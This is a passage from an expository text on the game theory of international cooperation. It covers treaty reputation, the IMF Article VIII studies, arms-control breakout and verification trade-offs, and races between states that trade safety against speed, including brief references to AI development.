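Their explanation is that the cost of keeping an agreement varies. Suppose a state gains 3 a year from a fishing treaty and 20 a year from an alliance, and each costs it 1 a year to keep in normal times but 5 in a recession. If the state looks only at that year, in a recession it breaks the fishing treaty and keeps the alliance. Its ally learns that the state will abandon a commitment worth 3 when keeping it costs 5, which is no reason to doubt a commitment worth 20. But a partner in another treaty that is worth only 2 to the state and also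 becomes costly in recessions has good reason to expect a breach.

On this view, a breach should lower other states' trust in the violator only for agreements that are subject to similar changes in cost and that the violator values no more than the one it broke. In the earlier example, *L* was 10. If only a fifth of the violator's future agreements meet both conditions, *L* falls to 2 and the expected loss falls to 1, which is too small to deter even the breach that gains 2.

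Downs and Jones illustrate the point with American payments. When they wrote, the United States was behind on its dues to the United Nations but had paid its NATO bills. Officials at each organisation knew about both records but based their plans on how the United States had treated their own organisation. Similarly, the NATO allies stood together against Slobodan Milošević's Yugoslavia during a dispute with one another over the banana trade. These examples fit the theory, but Downs and Jones don't systematically measure how far distrust spread after breaches.

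If Downs and Jones are right, reputation protects large economies more than small states, which need the protection more. A state that breaks a valuable agreement with a large economy gives all its less valued partners reason to expect the same. If it breaks a minor agreement with a small state, its large partners can assume that it values them more. Treaties on shared goods such as clean air work differently, because a breach affects all members whatever their size. The damage to the violator's reputation then depends on how much it valued the treaty as a whole. Downs and Jones expect reputation to strengthen trade and security agreements most, and those on the environment and human rights least. They admit that little is known about how far the costs of different treaties rise and fall together.

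These reputations can be only partly separate. Some causes of breach, such as a government's impatience or lack of money, affect many fields at once. Keeping separate records also takes a lot of information, and Downs and Jones accept that states may not distinguish between agreements as finely as the theory requires. If so, a breach will damage the violator's standing in more fields than it should. A new government's reputations are also less separate at first, because nobody yet has a record of which agreements it keeps.

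### New governments and hidden motives

The legal scholar Rachel Brewster objects that treating a state as one lasting actor hides the people who make its decisions. Leaders may discount losses that will fall on their successors, and other states may judge the government in office instead of the state. Suppose the future deals worth 10 in the example would bring the state 1 a year for ten years. A president with two years left in office would lose only 2 of that if a breach were detected, or 1 on average given the even odds of detection. A breach that gains 2 at once would then tempt the president, although it is bad for the country. If other states also don't hold the breach against the next government, the country loses less.

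Jonathan Mercer raised a different problem in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). He studied reputations for resolve, meaning a state's willingness to risk war for its aims, in crises between the European powers before the First World War. His theory, which draws on psychology, is that observers tend to explain behaviour they dislike by the actor's character and behaviour they like by the actor's circumstances. Only explanations based on character create a reputation, because circumstances may change. An ally that stands firm therefore gets little credit for resolve, since its partners think the situation forced it to.

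Mercer's argument was not about treaties, and its implications for them aren't obvious. If it applies to them, a breach would damage the violator's reputation with the states it harmed, because they would blame it on the violator's character. States that welcomed the breach would find excuses for it. Keeping a treaty would earn a state little trust, because its partners would assume that it had no reason to cheat.

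Downs and Jones agree with Mercer that decision-makers look at the specifics of a situation and don't simply infer behaviour in one area from behaviour in another. But unlike Mercer, they don't think this is irrational or a problem for game theory. If an observer knows that a recession caused a breach and that the recession is over, the observer is right not to expect another breach.

### How lenders treat governments

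Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007) offers some of the best evidence that reputation can hold agreements together. It examines three centuries of lending to governments, where creditors have usually had no court that could make a sovereign borrower pay. Investors charged new borrowers more than established ones, and the difference shrank as the new borrowers repaid. A default during a depression hurt a government's credit less than one in good times, and a government that kept paying when investors expected it to default gained the most. Argentina, for instance, kept servicing its national debt in the 1930s when most of Latin America had stopped.

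This answers part of Mercer's objection. Investors did explain defaults by circumstances, but they still formed views of borrowers' reputations, because they learned more from a payment made in hard times than from one made in good times. Tomz's work also weakens Brewster's objection for government debt. Lenders can hold a new government to its predecessor's debts by making new loans depend on repayment, and most governments want to borrow. A change of government may still alter what lenders expect, and Tomz's theory allows for that.

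Another case comes from the 1840s, when several American states had stopped paying their foreign creditors. The creditors could not sue in federal court, yet the states agreed to repay them. Downs and Jones cite William English, who attributes the states' decision to concern for their reputation.

Debt is unusually well suited to enforcement by reputation, though. Everyone can see a missed payment, so *d* is close to 1. A lender with a small doubt can charge a slightly higher interest rate and earn more by doing so. A government that doubts its partner in an arms treaty has no similar option and may have to choose between signing and staying out. The success of reputation with debt also does not show that distrust spreads between fields, since lenders were judging borrowers by how they had treated other lenders.

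### Why most states keep most treaties

States keep most of their treaties, and in a 1998 review of the research the political scientist Beth Simmons noted that even some leading sceptics about international law would admit this. Scholars disagree about why. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that governments generally intend to comply and rarely break treaties by calculation. They blamed most breaches on ambiguous wording, states' limited capacity to do what they had promised, and unforeseen social or economic changes. The remedy would then be clearer rules and technical help. Their later work, however, relies on reputation, arguing that a state that breaks a commitment damages its name as a reliable partner. A state may fear that loss even if no one imposes a formal penalty.

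Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that most treaties require little. They measure the *depth* of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A state that plans to build 90 missiles and signs a limit of 100 will comply perfectly without changing its plans. If the limit were 60, it would have to give up 30 missiles and would be tempted to cheat every year. Deeper agreements therefore need more enforcement.

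Each side could be right about different treaties. A poor country that lacks the staff to monitor its own factories may need training more than threats. But Downs and Jones warn that governments have less reason to prevent their next breach if other countries excuse every breach that has a temporary cause.

A compliance rate cannot settle the matter, because it doesn't show what the same states would have done if they hadn't signed. Researchers have tried to find this out for one treaty commitment.

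### The test on IMF members

Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments abroad for things like imports and interest. An importer who needs foreign currency to pay a bill, for example, must be able to get it. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and new members may keep their existing restrictions under transitional rules until they are ready to accept. The IMF rarely punishes a breach and other members rarely retaliate, so any penalty would have to come mainly from investors and traders, who can take their business to another country.

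In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) examined 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. In the raw data, countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for those that had not. Much of this gap could have other causes, such as greater wealth, so Simmons compared countries with similar economic conditions and similar recent policies. She estimated that a country would impose restrictions with a probability of 0.87 if it had not accepted Article VIII and 0.69 if it had. The effect was largest two years after a country last had restrictions, when the commitment lowered the probability by about 27 percentage points, and it disappeared after six years.

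Simmons attributes the effect to reputation. Countries that had accepted the article broke it more often when others in their region did, and she argues that investors find it harder to single out one offender among many. Countries with a strong rule of law at home, which have a better reputation to lose, were also much more likely to comply. Pressure from the IMF does not seem to explain the results, since countries borrowing from it were more likely to restrict payments. The evidence for Simmons's explanation is indirect, however, because the study measures what governments did, not how investors responded.

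von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data and asked whether the countries that signed were different to begin with. Her comparison is with a drug trial in which the patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug. The IMF usually encouraged a country to accept Article VIII only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing. In those years their behaviour was already statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had signed.

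Some of the differences between signatories and others, such as a government's commitment to open markets, can't be measured directly. Von Stein therefore used a model with one equation for whether a country signs, another for whether a signatory restricts payments and a third for whether a non-signatory does. The model allows unmeasured causes of signing to affect restrictions too, and she found that whatever led countries to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. For an average non-signatory, she estimated that signing would have made new restrictions about 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after it lifted its old ones, but that the effect would have almost disappeared by the second year. She concluded that selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect that a standard analysis would find, depending on the time since the last restriction.

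Restrictions could have fallen before signing because of the treaty, if governments wanted to establish a good reputation before they joined. von Stein doubts this because restrictions became somewhat more common again a couple of years after signing, which doesn't fit with governments trying to protect a new reputation. Countries that eventually signed had also behaved differently from those that never did, even long before signing.

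Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract states that mean to comply and hold them to it later. They also found that one variable in von Stein's model predicts signing almost perfectly, which prevents the method from producing a valid estimate. When they ran the model without its correction for unmeasured causes, the estimated effect in the first year since the last restriction rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the difference from Simmons's original figure therefore came from other choices, especially how each model accounted for the time since the last restriction.

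Simmons and Hopkins matched signatories with non-signatories that had looked almost the same over the previous four years, and found suitable pairs for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their partners, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1. The interval is wide, and matching cannot rule out unmeasured differences, although Simmons and Hopkins tried to measure a government's political will by its other liberal policies.

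The matched signatories were also unusual. In one matched sample, 66% still had restrictions in the year before signing, by which time the share among all signatories had fallen to 31%. Since the IMF generally did not let a country accept Article VIII while it restricted payments, many of the matched signatories must have lifted their restrictions in order to join. The comparison may therefore partly measure the effect of that entry condition, and reputation may only partly explain why the restrictions were still off a year later.

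Both sides find that signing made some difference in the first year or so. Their estimates depend too much on the choice of model to show much more about the size of the effect. The setting also favoured reputation, because the IMF published data on each country's restrictions and investors could easily go elsewhere. Since the effect was modest and brief even under these conditions, there is little reason to expect reputation alone to sustain a deep agreement that outsiders find hard to monitor.

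von Stein sees another use for such treaties, as a screen. Aumann had objected that a promise reveals nothing if a state that means to cheat would make it too. Suppose a cheat can gain 5 from its partners' trust before they notice, while a state that means to comply gains 20 over the years. If signing is free, both will sign. If a state must first make reforms that cost it 8, only the sincere one will, so its signature tells the others something. An arms treaty could work in a similar way by requiring states to destroy some weapons before they join. But a screen only selects states that want to comply at the time. If a recession or a new government later changes what a state wants, von Stein's results suggest that its signature will do little to hold it.

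## Why military restraint is harder to sustain

Trading partners and creditors can usually respond to a breach after it happens. A lender whose borrower defaults, for example, loses money but can refuse the next loan. Rivals that limit their arms can't count on that chance, because a breach may give one side an advantage that no later response can undo. The other side may lose a war and be unable to retaliate. States can also hide a weapons programme more easily than a tariff or a missed debt payment, and the inspections that would uncover it carry dangers of their own.

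### The security dilemma

Two states that lower their tariffs can both become richer, but they can't both gain a military advantage over each other. A government that wants military superiority will therefore be tempted to break any agreement to limit arms.

Even if most governments would settle for being safe, military restraint could still be hard to sustain. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from the favourable case in which every state likes mutual disarmament best, as the hunters like the stag. In that case too, many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem known as the *security dilemma*. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign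 secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while a superior British fleet would bring Britain no closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were half right, since they overlooked what their own navy could do to Germany.

In Jervis's account, the main cause of the dilemma is the fear of being the only one to show restraint. In the earlier stag hunt, a state had to be only 50% sure that the other side would keep the deal. But if disarming alone could cost a state its independence, the payoff for doing so might be −20 instead of 0, and the state would have to be more than 95% sure. Few governments can be that sure, because even a well-meaning rival may change leaders.

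A British army memo of 1903 shows how this fear can narrow the options officials consider. It compared British and Russian plans for railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, Britain would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memo recommended building, and Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

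The dilemma is more severe for some weapons than for others. Jervis argues that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether defensive weapons differ from offensive ones.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **The same weapons serve both** | States can protect themselves only by threatening others. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | States can be fairly secure together if they don't demand too much. Most periods of history resemble this. |
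| **Different weapons serve each** | States can arm without threatening others, but aggression may succeed. | States can be secure together, and an aggressor gives itself away by what it builds. |

Governments' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can matter more than the balance itself. Before 1914, governments remembered Bismarck's short, decisive wars and expected the attacker to win again. But trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if governments had understood this, they would have been in the bottom right cell of the table, where nobody gains by striking first.

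Nuclear missiles are a partial exception. A land-based missile can destroy another land-based missile in its silo, so when one side builds more of them, the other becomes less sure that it could retaliate. Missiles on submarines can destroy cities but are of little use for attacking other submarines. If both sides relied on them, each could build as many as it liked without the other having to respond. Critics replied that a larger arsenal might still make a state look more resolute, or give it an advantage in a limited nuclear war. Jervis answered that both concerns rest largely on beliefs, which American officials could change by consistently saying that a secure ability to retaliate was enough. The claim that states arm to gain an advantage over each other therefore fits weapons that threaten the rival's own defences much better than weapons that don't.

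### A breach that ends the game

The formulas for repeated dealings don't cover a *breakout*, which is a breach meant to win a lasting advantage before the others can respond.

Suppose a breakout succeeds with probability π (pi). If it succeeds, the violator gets B in every round from then on. If it fails, the agreement collapses and the violator gets P in every round. On average, the attempt is worth πB + (1 − π)P per round, while complying is worth R. The state complies if

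π ≤ (R − P)/(B − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and B = 10, the limit is 2/9, or about 22%. A state will attempt a breakout if it thinks its chance of success is higher than that.

The discount factor δ does not appear in this condition. In the earlier formulas, a patient state complied because one round of gains would lose it many rounds of cooperation. Here the effects of success and failure last equally long, so a more patient state gives both more weight in the same proportion, and δ cancels out. Patience can even make compliance less likely. Suppose the breakout first requires a secret weapons programme that costs 5. A state with a δ of 0.5 will then comply as long as its chance of success is below 50%, but a state with a δ of 0.9 will comply only if the chance is below 28%, because it gives the initial cost less weight relative to later payoffs.

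The other parties can still make breakouts less likely to succeed by detecting and stopping them. Suppose an undetected breakout always succeeds, and the others detect 90% of attempts and stop 80% of those they detect. Then 28% of attempts succeed, which is too many for the deal to hold. If they stopped 90% of those they detect, only 19% would succeed and the deal would hold. They have to act within the *response window*, the time from the start of a breakout until a response no longer helps. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this idea to a pause in AI development, where the window shrinks as computing power grows.

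The chance of success at which a state would break out also depends on the stakes. If B were 50 instead of 10, the state would break out at any chance above 4%. If B stayed at 10 but a failed breakout led to a war worth −20, it would break out only if its chance was above 77%. This fits Jervis's view that cooperation is easiest when a state would lose little if the other side cheated but a lot if the agreement broke down. He also suggests splitting a large exchange into many small ones. If rivals each scrap ten missiles at a time, they can check that the other has done so before scrapping the next ten, and neither gains much by cheating at any one step.

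This argument is weak because it assumes that B lasts forever. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for only four years after 1945. If a successful breakout brings 10 for five rounds, followed by an arms race worth 1, the limit again depends on how patient the state is. At a δ of 0.9, it rises from 22% to 54%. At 0.98, a state would comply even if its breakout were certain to succeed. The strict condition therefore fits conquest, or a lead that the winner can use to keep everyone else from catching up, but it exaggerates the danger from a weapon that rivals can soon copy.

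Policymakers disagree about which case they face. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters of the programme, whom Jervis quotes, said catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviets had the bomb first. Large states have usually survived more setbacks than their leaders expected them to, but a government that wrongly assumes it can survive one may be unable to recover.

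### Hidden breaches

A state that can arm in secret has a better chance of a successful breakout, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this isn't enough to explain why states so rarely limit their weapons. A government may have no way to prove how determined it is, but it can prove that a building is not a missile factory by letting its rival look inside. Secrecy therefore explains why treaties need inspectors, but not why states refuse to admit them when an arms race is so expensive for both sides.

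Coe and Vaynman model a state that could arm and a rival that tries to watch it. In each round the rival offers a settlement of whatever the two dispute, and the first state decides whether to invest secretly in new weapons. Under an arms control deal, it promises not to invest and gets a more generous settlement in return. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with those used above, a deal that the state will keep exists when

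δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλW − k.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. It rises with λ, the chance that one round of investment produces the weapons, and with W, how much better off the state would be with the weapons than if its rival caught and punished it. It falls with *k*, the cost of investing. On the left, G is what the two sides save by having a deal, so it is the most the rival can offer as a reward. The state loses this reward if its cheating is discovered, either because the weapons appear or because the rival detects the investment first, which happens with probability τ (tau).

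A state that can build a weapon quickly needs closer watching than one that can't. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is also easier to monitor than a ban, because a few hidden weapons matter far more when the other side has none. Monitoring is harder when the weapon looks like something civilian. Spies can tell a battleship from a cargo ship, but Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be much harder to distinguish from ordinary software. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so governments also have to worry that limiting a weapon will restrict valuable civilian technology.

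In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections had no side effects, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting a breach might be, because the parties can adjust the terms. The breakout condition holds the terms fixed, so a state with a 40% chance of success cheats even if its rival is watching. The breakout is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 per round, while the deal is worth only 3. If the terms can change, the rival can make concessions until the deal is worth 4.6 to that state. The rival may well gain by doing so if the alternative is an expensive arms race.

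Two states that both have a good chance of breaking out can't each buy the other off in this way. If inspection were perfect, though, neither could get a head start, so a breach would only begin the open race that both signed the deal to avoid. Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

### Inspections that reveal too much

An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles may also learn where its guards stand and how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*. An agreement has to be transparent enough to deter cheating, but not so transparent that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

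For example, suppose a state can detect 40% of its rival's breakouts by satellite and can stop every breakout it detects. With the payoffs used above, it has to detect 78% of them. If each site its inspectors can visit adds 10 percentage points, they need access to four sites. Suppose also that attacking the rival is worth 1 to the inspecting state without inspections, and 0.4 more for each site inspected. With four sites open, an attack is worth 2.6, which is less than the 3 that the inspecting state gets from the deal, so the inspected state is safe. But if each site adds 0.6, an attack is worth 3.4. The inspected state can then safely open at most three sites, and the inspecting state would detect no more than 70% of breakouts, so there is no deal.

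Coe and Vaynman's main example of a severe trade-off is Iraq between the Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States had good reason to doubt that Iraq had stopped. Iraq had concealed its nuclear work before the Gulf War, and continued to hide most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. A more convincing check would have had to cover Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide serious weapons work, and the office responsible for concealing the weapons. But such a check could have made Saddam easier to assassinate, because he lived in the palaces and the same office protected him.

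The United States was meanwhile helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost every inspection Iraq obstructed was at a site where it might have done so. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

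Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off the two governments would have reached a deal and avoided the war. There is good evidence that Saddam feared the inspections, but their conclusion also depends on the United States having been willing to leave a disarmed Saddam in power. It may not have been, since it was encouraging coups against him.

A neutral inspectorate could solve the problem by reporting only whether a state complies. But a state might not trust one, since the CIA penetrated the United Nations team in Iraq, which was supposed to be neutral. Another solution is to inspect only places that hold few secrets. Iran's nuclear deal with the United States and other powers provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, which are mostly civilian, but not of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a gap, but Coe and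 Vaynman reply that Iran might have found a deal that covered those bases too dangerous to sign, and that imperfect monitoring can be enough.

### Promises about future power

Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't find out what a government will demand once its country becomes stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how this can lead to war even between states that know everything about each other's strength and aims.

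In an example with the same logic, two states divide territory worth 1 a year. A war would destroy 20% of the territory's value and leave the rest to the winner. State A has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but state B is growing fast, and from next year A's chance will be only 30%. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year to A and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to B. Both would do better with a permanent split of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

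B would gladly promise that split today, but next year A could get only 0.24 a year by fighting, so B would have no reason to leave it more. Even if B handed over everything this year, A would average just 0.32 a year at a δ of 0.9, so it attacks now. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 65%, A could average 0.57 a year by waiting and would keep the peace. As Powell puts it, if the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the once-weak state is certain to want to go back on its promise. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* notes that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would later be worthless.

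This affects arms treaties in at least two ways. A limit that reflects today's balance of power may not last once one party can afford to build far more. Disarming can itself shift the balance, since a state that scraps its weapons first has less to bargain with afterwards. Powell finds the same mechanism when states bargain over things that affect their future strength, such as the Golan Heights, the high ground that Israel took from Syria in 1967.

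Debs and Monteiro have shown that the commitment problem largely disappears when the shift in power comes from new weapons and the other side can see them being built. The other side can then threaten to attack or to build its own, and if the threat is credible, the first state does not arm. In such cases, better monitoring also solves the commitment problem. Monitoring doesn't help when the shift comes from economic growth, which the other side can already see but can do very little about.

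A state also has less reason to attack if war would destroy more of what it is fighting over. If war destroyed 80% of the territory's value in the example, attacking now would be worth only 0.14 a year to A. Waiting would be worth up to 0.15, so A could keep the peace even though its chances of winning were about to fall sharply. This may be partly why nuclear powers have lived through large shifts in power without a major war. In Powell's account, a state may also prefer to fight if deterring an attack year after year costs more than it expects to lose by trying to eliminate the threat. An arms treaty could remove this reason for war by letting both sides spend less on deterrence.

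### The naval treaties between the wars

The treaties the great powers made after the First World War show how much these conditions differ between weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the later London treaty limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships. Although they provided for no inspections, they restrained naval competition until the mid-1930s.

Coe and Vaynman attribute this to how hard it was to hide a battleship. Shipyards built battleships mostly in the open and took years to finish each one, so spies and newspapers could report the work long before the ship was ready. The British Admiralty expected to learn of a new battleship before long "from one source or another". A French delegate observed that nobody could prepare a dockyard and lay a keel without the world knowing. A navy might have hidden a little extra tonnage, but not enough to matter, so π in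 the breakout condition was close to zero.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed on none. Countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly, and factories that made passenger planes could switch to bombers. Inspection could have dealt with this. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Allied officials had supervised German disarmament closely, and both the British and the French believed it had worked. But Britain would not accept such inspections at home. The Admiralty warned that they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise once it saw how low the stocks were. The United States worried about what inspections might reveal to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

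The powers could also have limited tanks and military vehicles by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made any violation obvious. Coe and Vaynman mention this option to show what countries would lose by banning a technology that everyone uses.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the end of the naval limits to political changes that led Germany and Japan to abandon them, rather than to a secret breakout. Reliable monitoring had protected the parties against surprise, but it couldn't make a government want to stay. The treaties' success was also limited while they lasted, since the powers spent less on large warships but continued to arm in other ways. The parties may also have chosen to limit battleships because they were very expensive and offered the largest savings. Still, British and American records show that officials thought about verification in the way the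 theory predicts.

### American and Soviet nuclear treaties

Both superpowers saw the problem with inspections early on. A 1951 CIA report observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. A 1959 Soviet disarmament proposal likewise accepted that inspections were necessary but warned that they would reveal information harmful to security. American offers of openness could also be self-interested. War on the Rocks notes that President Eisenhower's proposal for "Open Skies" flights promised the United States an intelligence windfall at a time when Soviet security depended on hiding how weak the country was.

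In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers of nuclear missiles and failed to agree. The later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) dealt with similar limits and succeeded. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites that had come into use in the meantime. The missiles sat in fixed silos, which each side could count from space without the other's permission.

The superpowers also agreed to limit anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. Jervis explains why they restricted a purely defensive weapon. Each side refrained from attacking partly because the other could destroy its cities in return. A state that could protect its cities would no longer fear this and could try to change the status quo by force. For the same reason, some experts opposed ABMs around cities but favoured them around missile silos, where they would protect the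 ability to retaliate. The limits on ABMs thus helped to keep the consequences of a failed breakout very severe for both sides, which did more to prevent an attack than signing an agreement could.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, could not be verified by satellite alone, because the missiles were small and rode on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it expected inspectors to discover the strengths and weaknesses of its other weapons. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factories that worked on stealth technology and radar.

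In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to only one production plant. They also devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but it would have had to hide many to gain much. Each side could now verify the limits without giving away its most important secrets.

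The change on the Soviet side was political as well as technical. According to memoirs and Politburo accounts, political leaders concluded that the military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This casts some doubt on the theory, because if new leaders can decide that a serious security risk was really bureaucratic embarrassment, then domestic politics determines how severe the trade-off looks. Coe and Vaynman play down domestic politics, but Jane Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives it a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary of the book, uncertainty caused by a change of leaders or by unrest can make arms control possible.

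The cases also can't show how often the trade-off prevents a deal. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Better inspection methods might not have prevented all of that spending, because some of those governments may simply have wanted to win.

Critics of arms control argue that detecting a breach doesn't guarantee a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States typically hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If this is right, good inspectors may achieve little. A state that detects 90% of breakouts but acts on only half of them stops 45%, far below the 78% needed in the example. Tolerating a minor breach can still make sense when the treaty restrains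 the other side in more important ways, but a rival that goes unpunished for small breaches may come to expect the same for a large one.

### Limits on the use of weapons

An agreement not to use a weapon is often easier to enforce than an agreement not to build it. A state may need years to discover a hidden factory, but it notices an attack at once and can usually respond in kind. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* gives the example of spy satellites. Each superpower could leave the other's satellites alone, on the understanding that if it shot them down, it would lose its own. Both wanted to keep their satellites working, and the loss of one is easy to detect.

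The laws of war, which protect prisoners and civilians and forbid certain weapons, also rely on the threat of retaliation. An army that mistreats prisoners risks having its own captured soldiers mistreated in return, and the enemy can retaliate without waiting for a court or an inspector.

*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) reports that states have a mixed record of complying with these laws. Morrow finds that reciprocity is stronger when both sides have ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that ratify are also more likely to comply, which suggests that their ratification signals a real intention to do so. Ratification makes no difference to how other governments behave. An enemy can therefore learn something from a state's signature only if that state would find it hard to break its commitment. Similarly, a treaty that requires difficult reforms can screen out insincere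 members.

Compliance is also lower on issues where individual soldiers have more opportunity to break the rules. For example, any soldier with a rifle can kill a prisoner, while the general staff decides whether to use poison gas. Retaliation works poorly against breaches by individual soldiers because a government may be unable to prevent them, and because the enemy can't tell whether anyone ordered them. The two sides may then punish each other for acts that neither government wanted, as the firms in Green and Porter's model do when demand happens to be weak.

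Morrow's later book, *Order within anarchy*, studies compliance across the twentieth century and finds that violations tend to come early in a war. This may be because states that never meant to comply have nothing to gain by waiting, or because a breach helps most when the enemy is unprepared for it. Neither explanation would reassure a state that fears a surprise attack.

Limits on use are still partly exposed to the breakout problem. They hold best when no single violation can decide the war, because the victim can then still respond. If a nuclear first strike could destroy the enemy's missiles on the ground, a promise not to strike first would be no easier to keep than a promise not to build. Jervis would make such a strike pointless by hiding the missiles. A state also needs the same kind of weapon to threaten retaliation in kind. If it has destroyed its own chemical weapons, it must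 find another way to punish an enemy that uses them, so a ban on possession can remove part of what enforced the ban on use.

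## Why safety restraint is harder to sustain under competition

Safety restraint is hard to sustain under competition because testing takes time, and a rival that skips it may finish first. This is true even though no government wants an accident and a safety agreement restricts states less than an arms limit does. An arms limit requires a state to build fewer weapons than it could, whereas a safety agreement lets it build the technology as long as it tests it properly first.

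### Who pays for care

In a *safety-performance trade-off*, more care lowers the risk of an accident but slows or weakens the system being built. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the example of the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that it might ignite the atmosphere and urged the American government to allow time for more calculations. The calculations made the danger look remote, though Teller and his colleagues worried until after the first test. The government was in a hurry because it did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

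A careful state bears the whole delay itself but shares the benefit of lower risk with every other state. Suppose two states race for a technology worth 10 to whichever finishes first. If there is an accident, the prize is destroyed and each state loses a further 2. If both take equal care, each has an even chance of winning, but a careless state beats a careful one 80% of the time. The winner has an accident 30% of the time if it was careless and 5% if it was careful.

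| One side's situation | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Careless, rival careful (T) | 0.8 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2) − 0.2 × 0.05 × 2 | 5.1 |
| Both careful (R) | 0.5 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 | 4.65 |
| Both careless (P) | 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 | 2.9 |
| Careful, rival careless (S) | 0.2 × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 2) − 0.8 × 0.3 × 2 | 1.4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If one state stops being careful while its rival stays careful, it gains only 0.45 and the rival loses 3.25. Most of the rival's loss comes from its smaller chance of getting the prize. The extra accident risk lowers each side's payoff by 0.4, but the careless state accepts this because its better chance at the prize is worth 0.85.

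The result depends on how much carelessness improves a state's chance of winning. If a careless state beat a careful one less than 73% of the time, neither state would gain by being the only one to abandon care, and the game would be a stag hunt. Below 65%, care would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A more harmful accident would also change the game.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a prisoner's dilemma more directly. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ (psi) is the strength of the rivalry. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so a state that pauses for safety while its rival continues becomes less secure. But the formula leaves out accidents, so racing always makes a state more secure than pausing does. If ψ is below 1, both states are even more secure when both race than when both pause, which is a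 deadlock. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1 or governments also value safety for its own sake.

### What keeps airlines and tanker owners careful

Airlines and shipowners also compete and lose time and money to safety. Their safety rules still hold fairly well because an airline needs other countries' airports and a shipowner, as with the tanker rules, needs other countries' ports. The European Union publishes a list of airlines that may not fly to its airports, and a listed airline loses those routes no matter how low its costs are.

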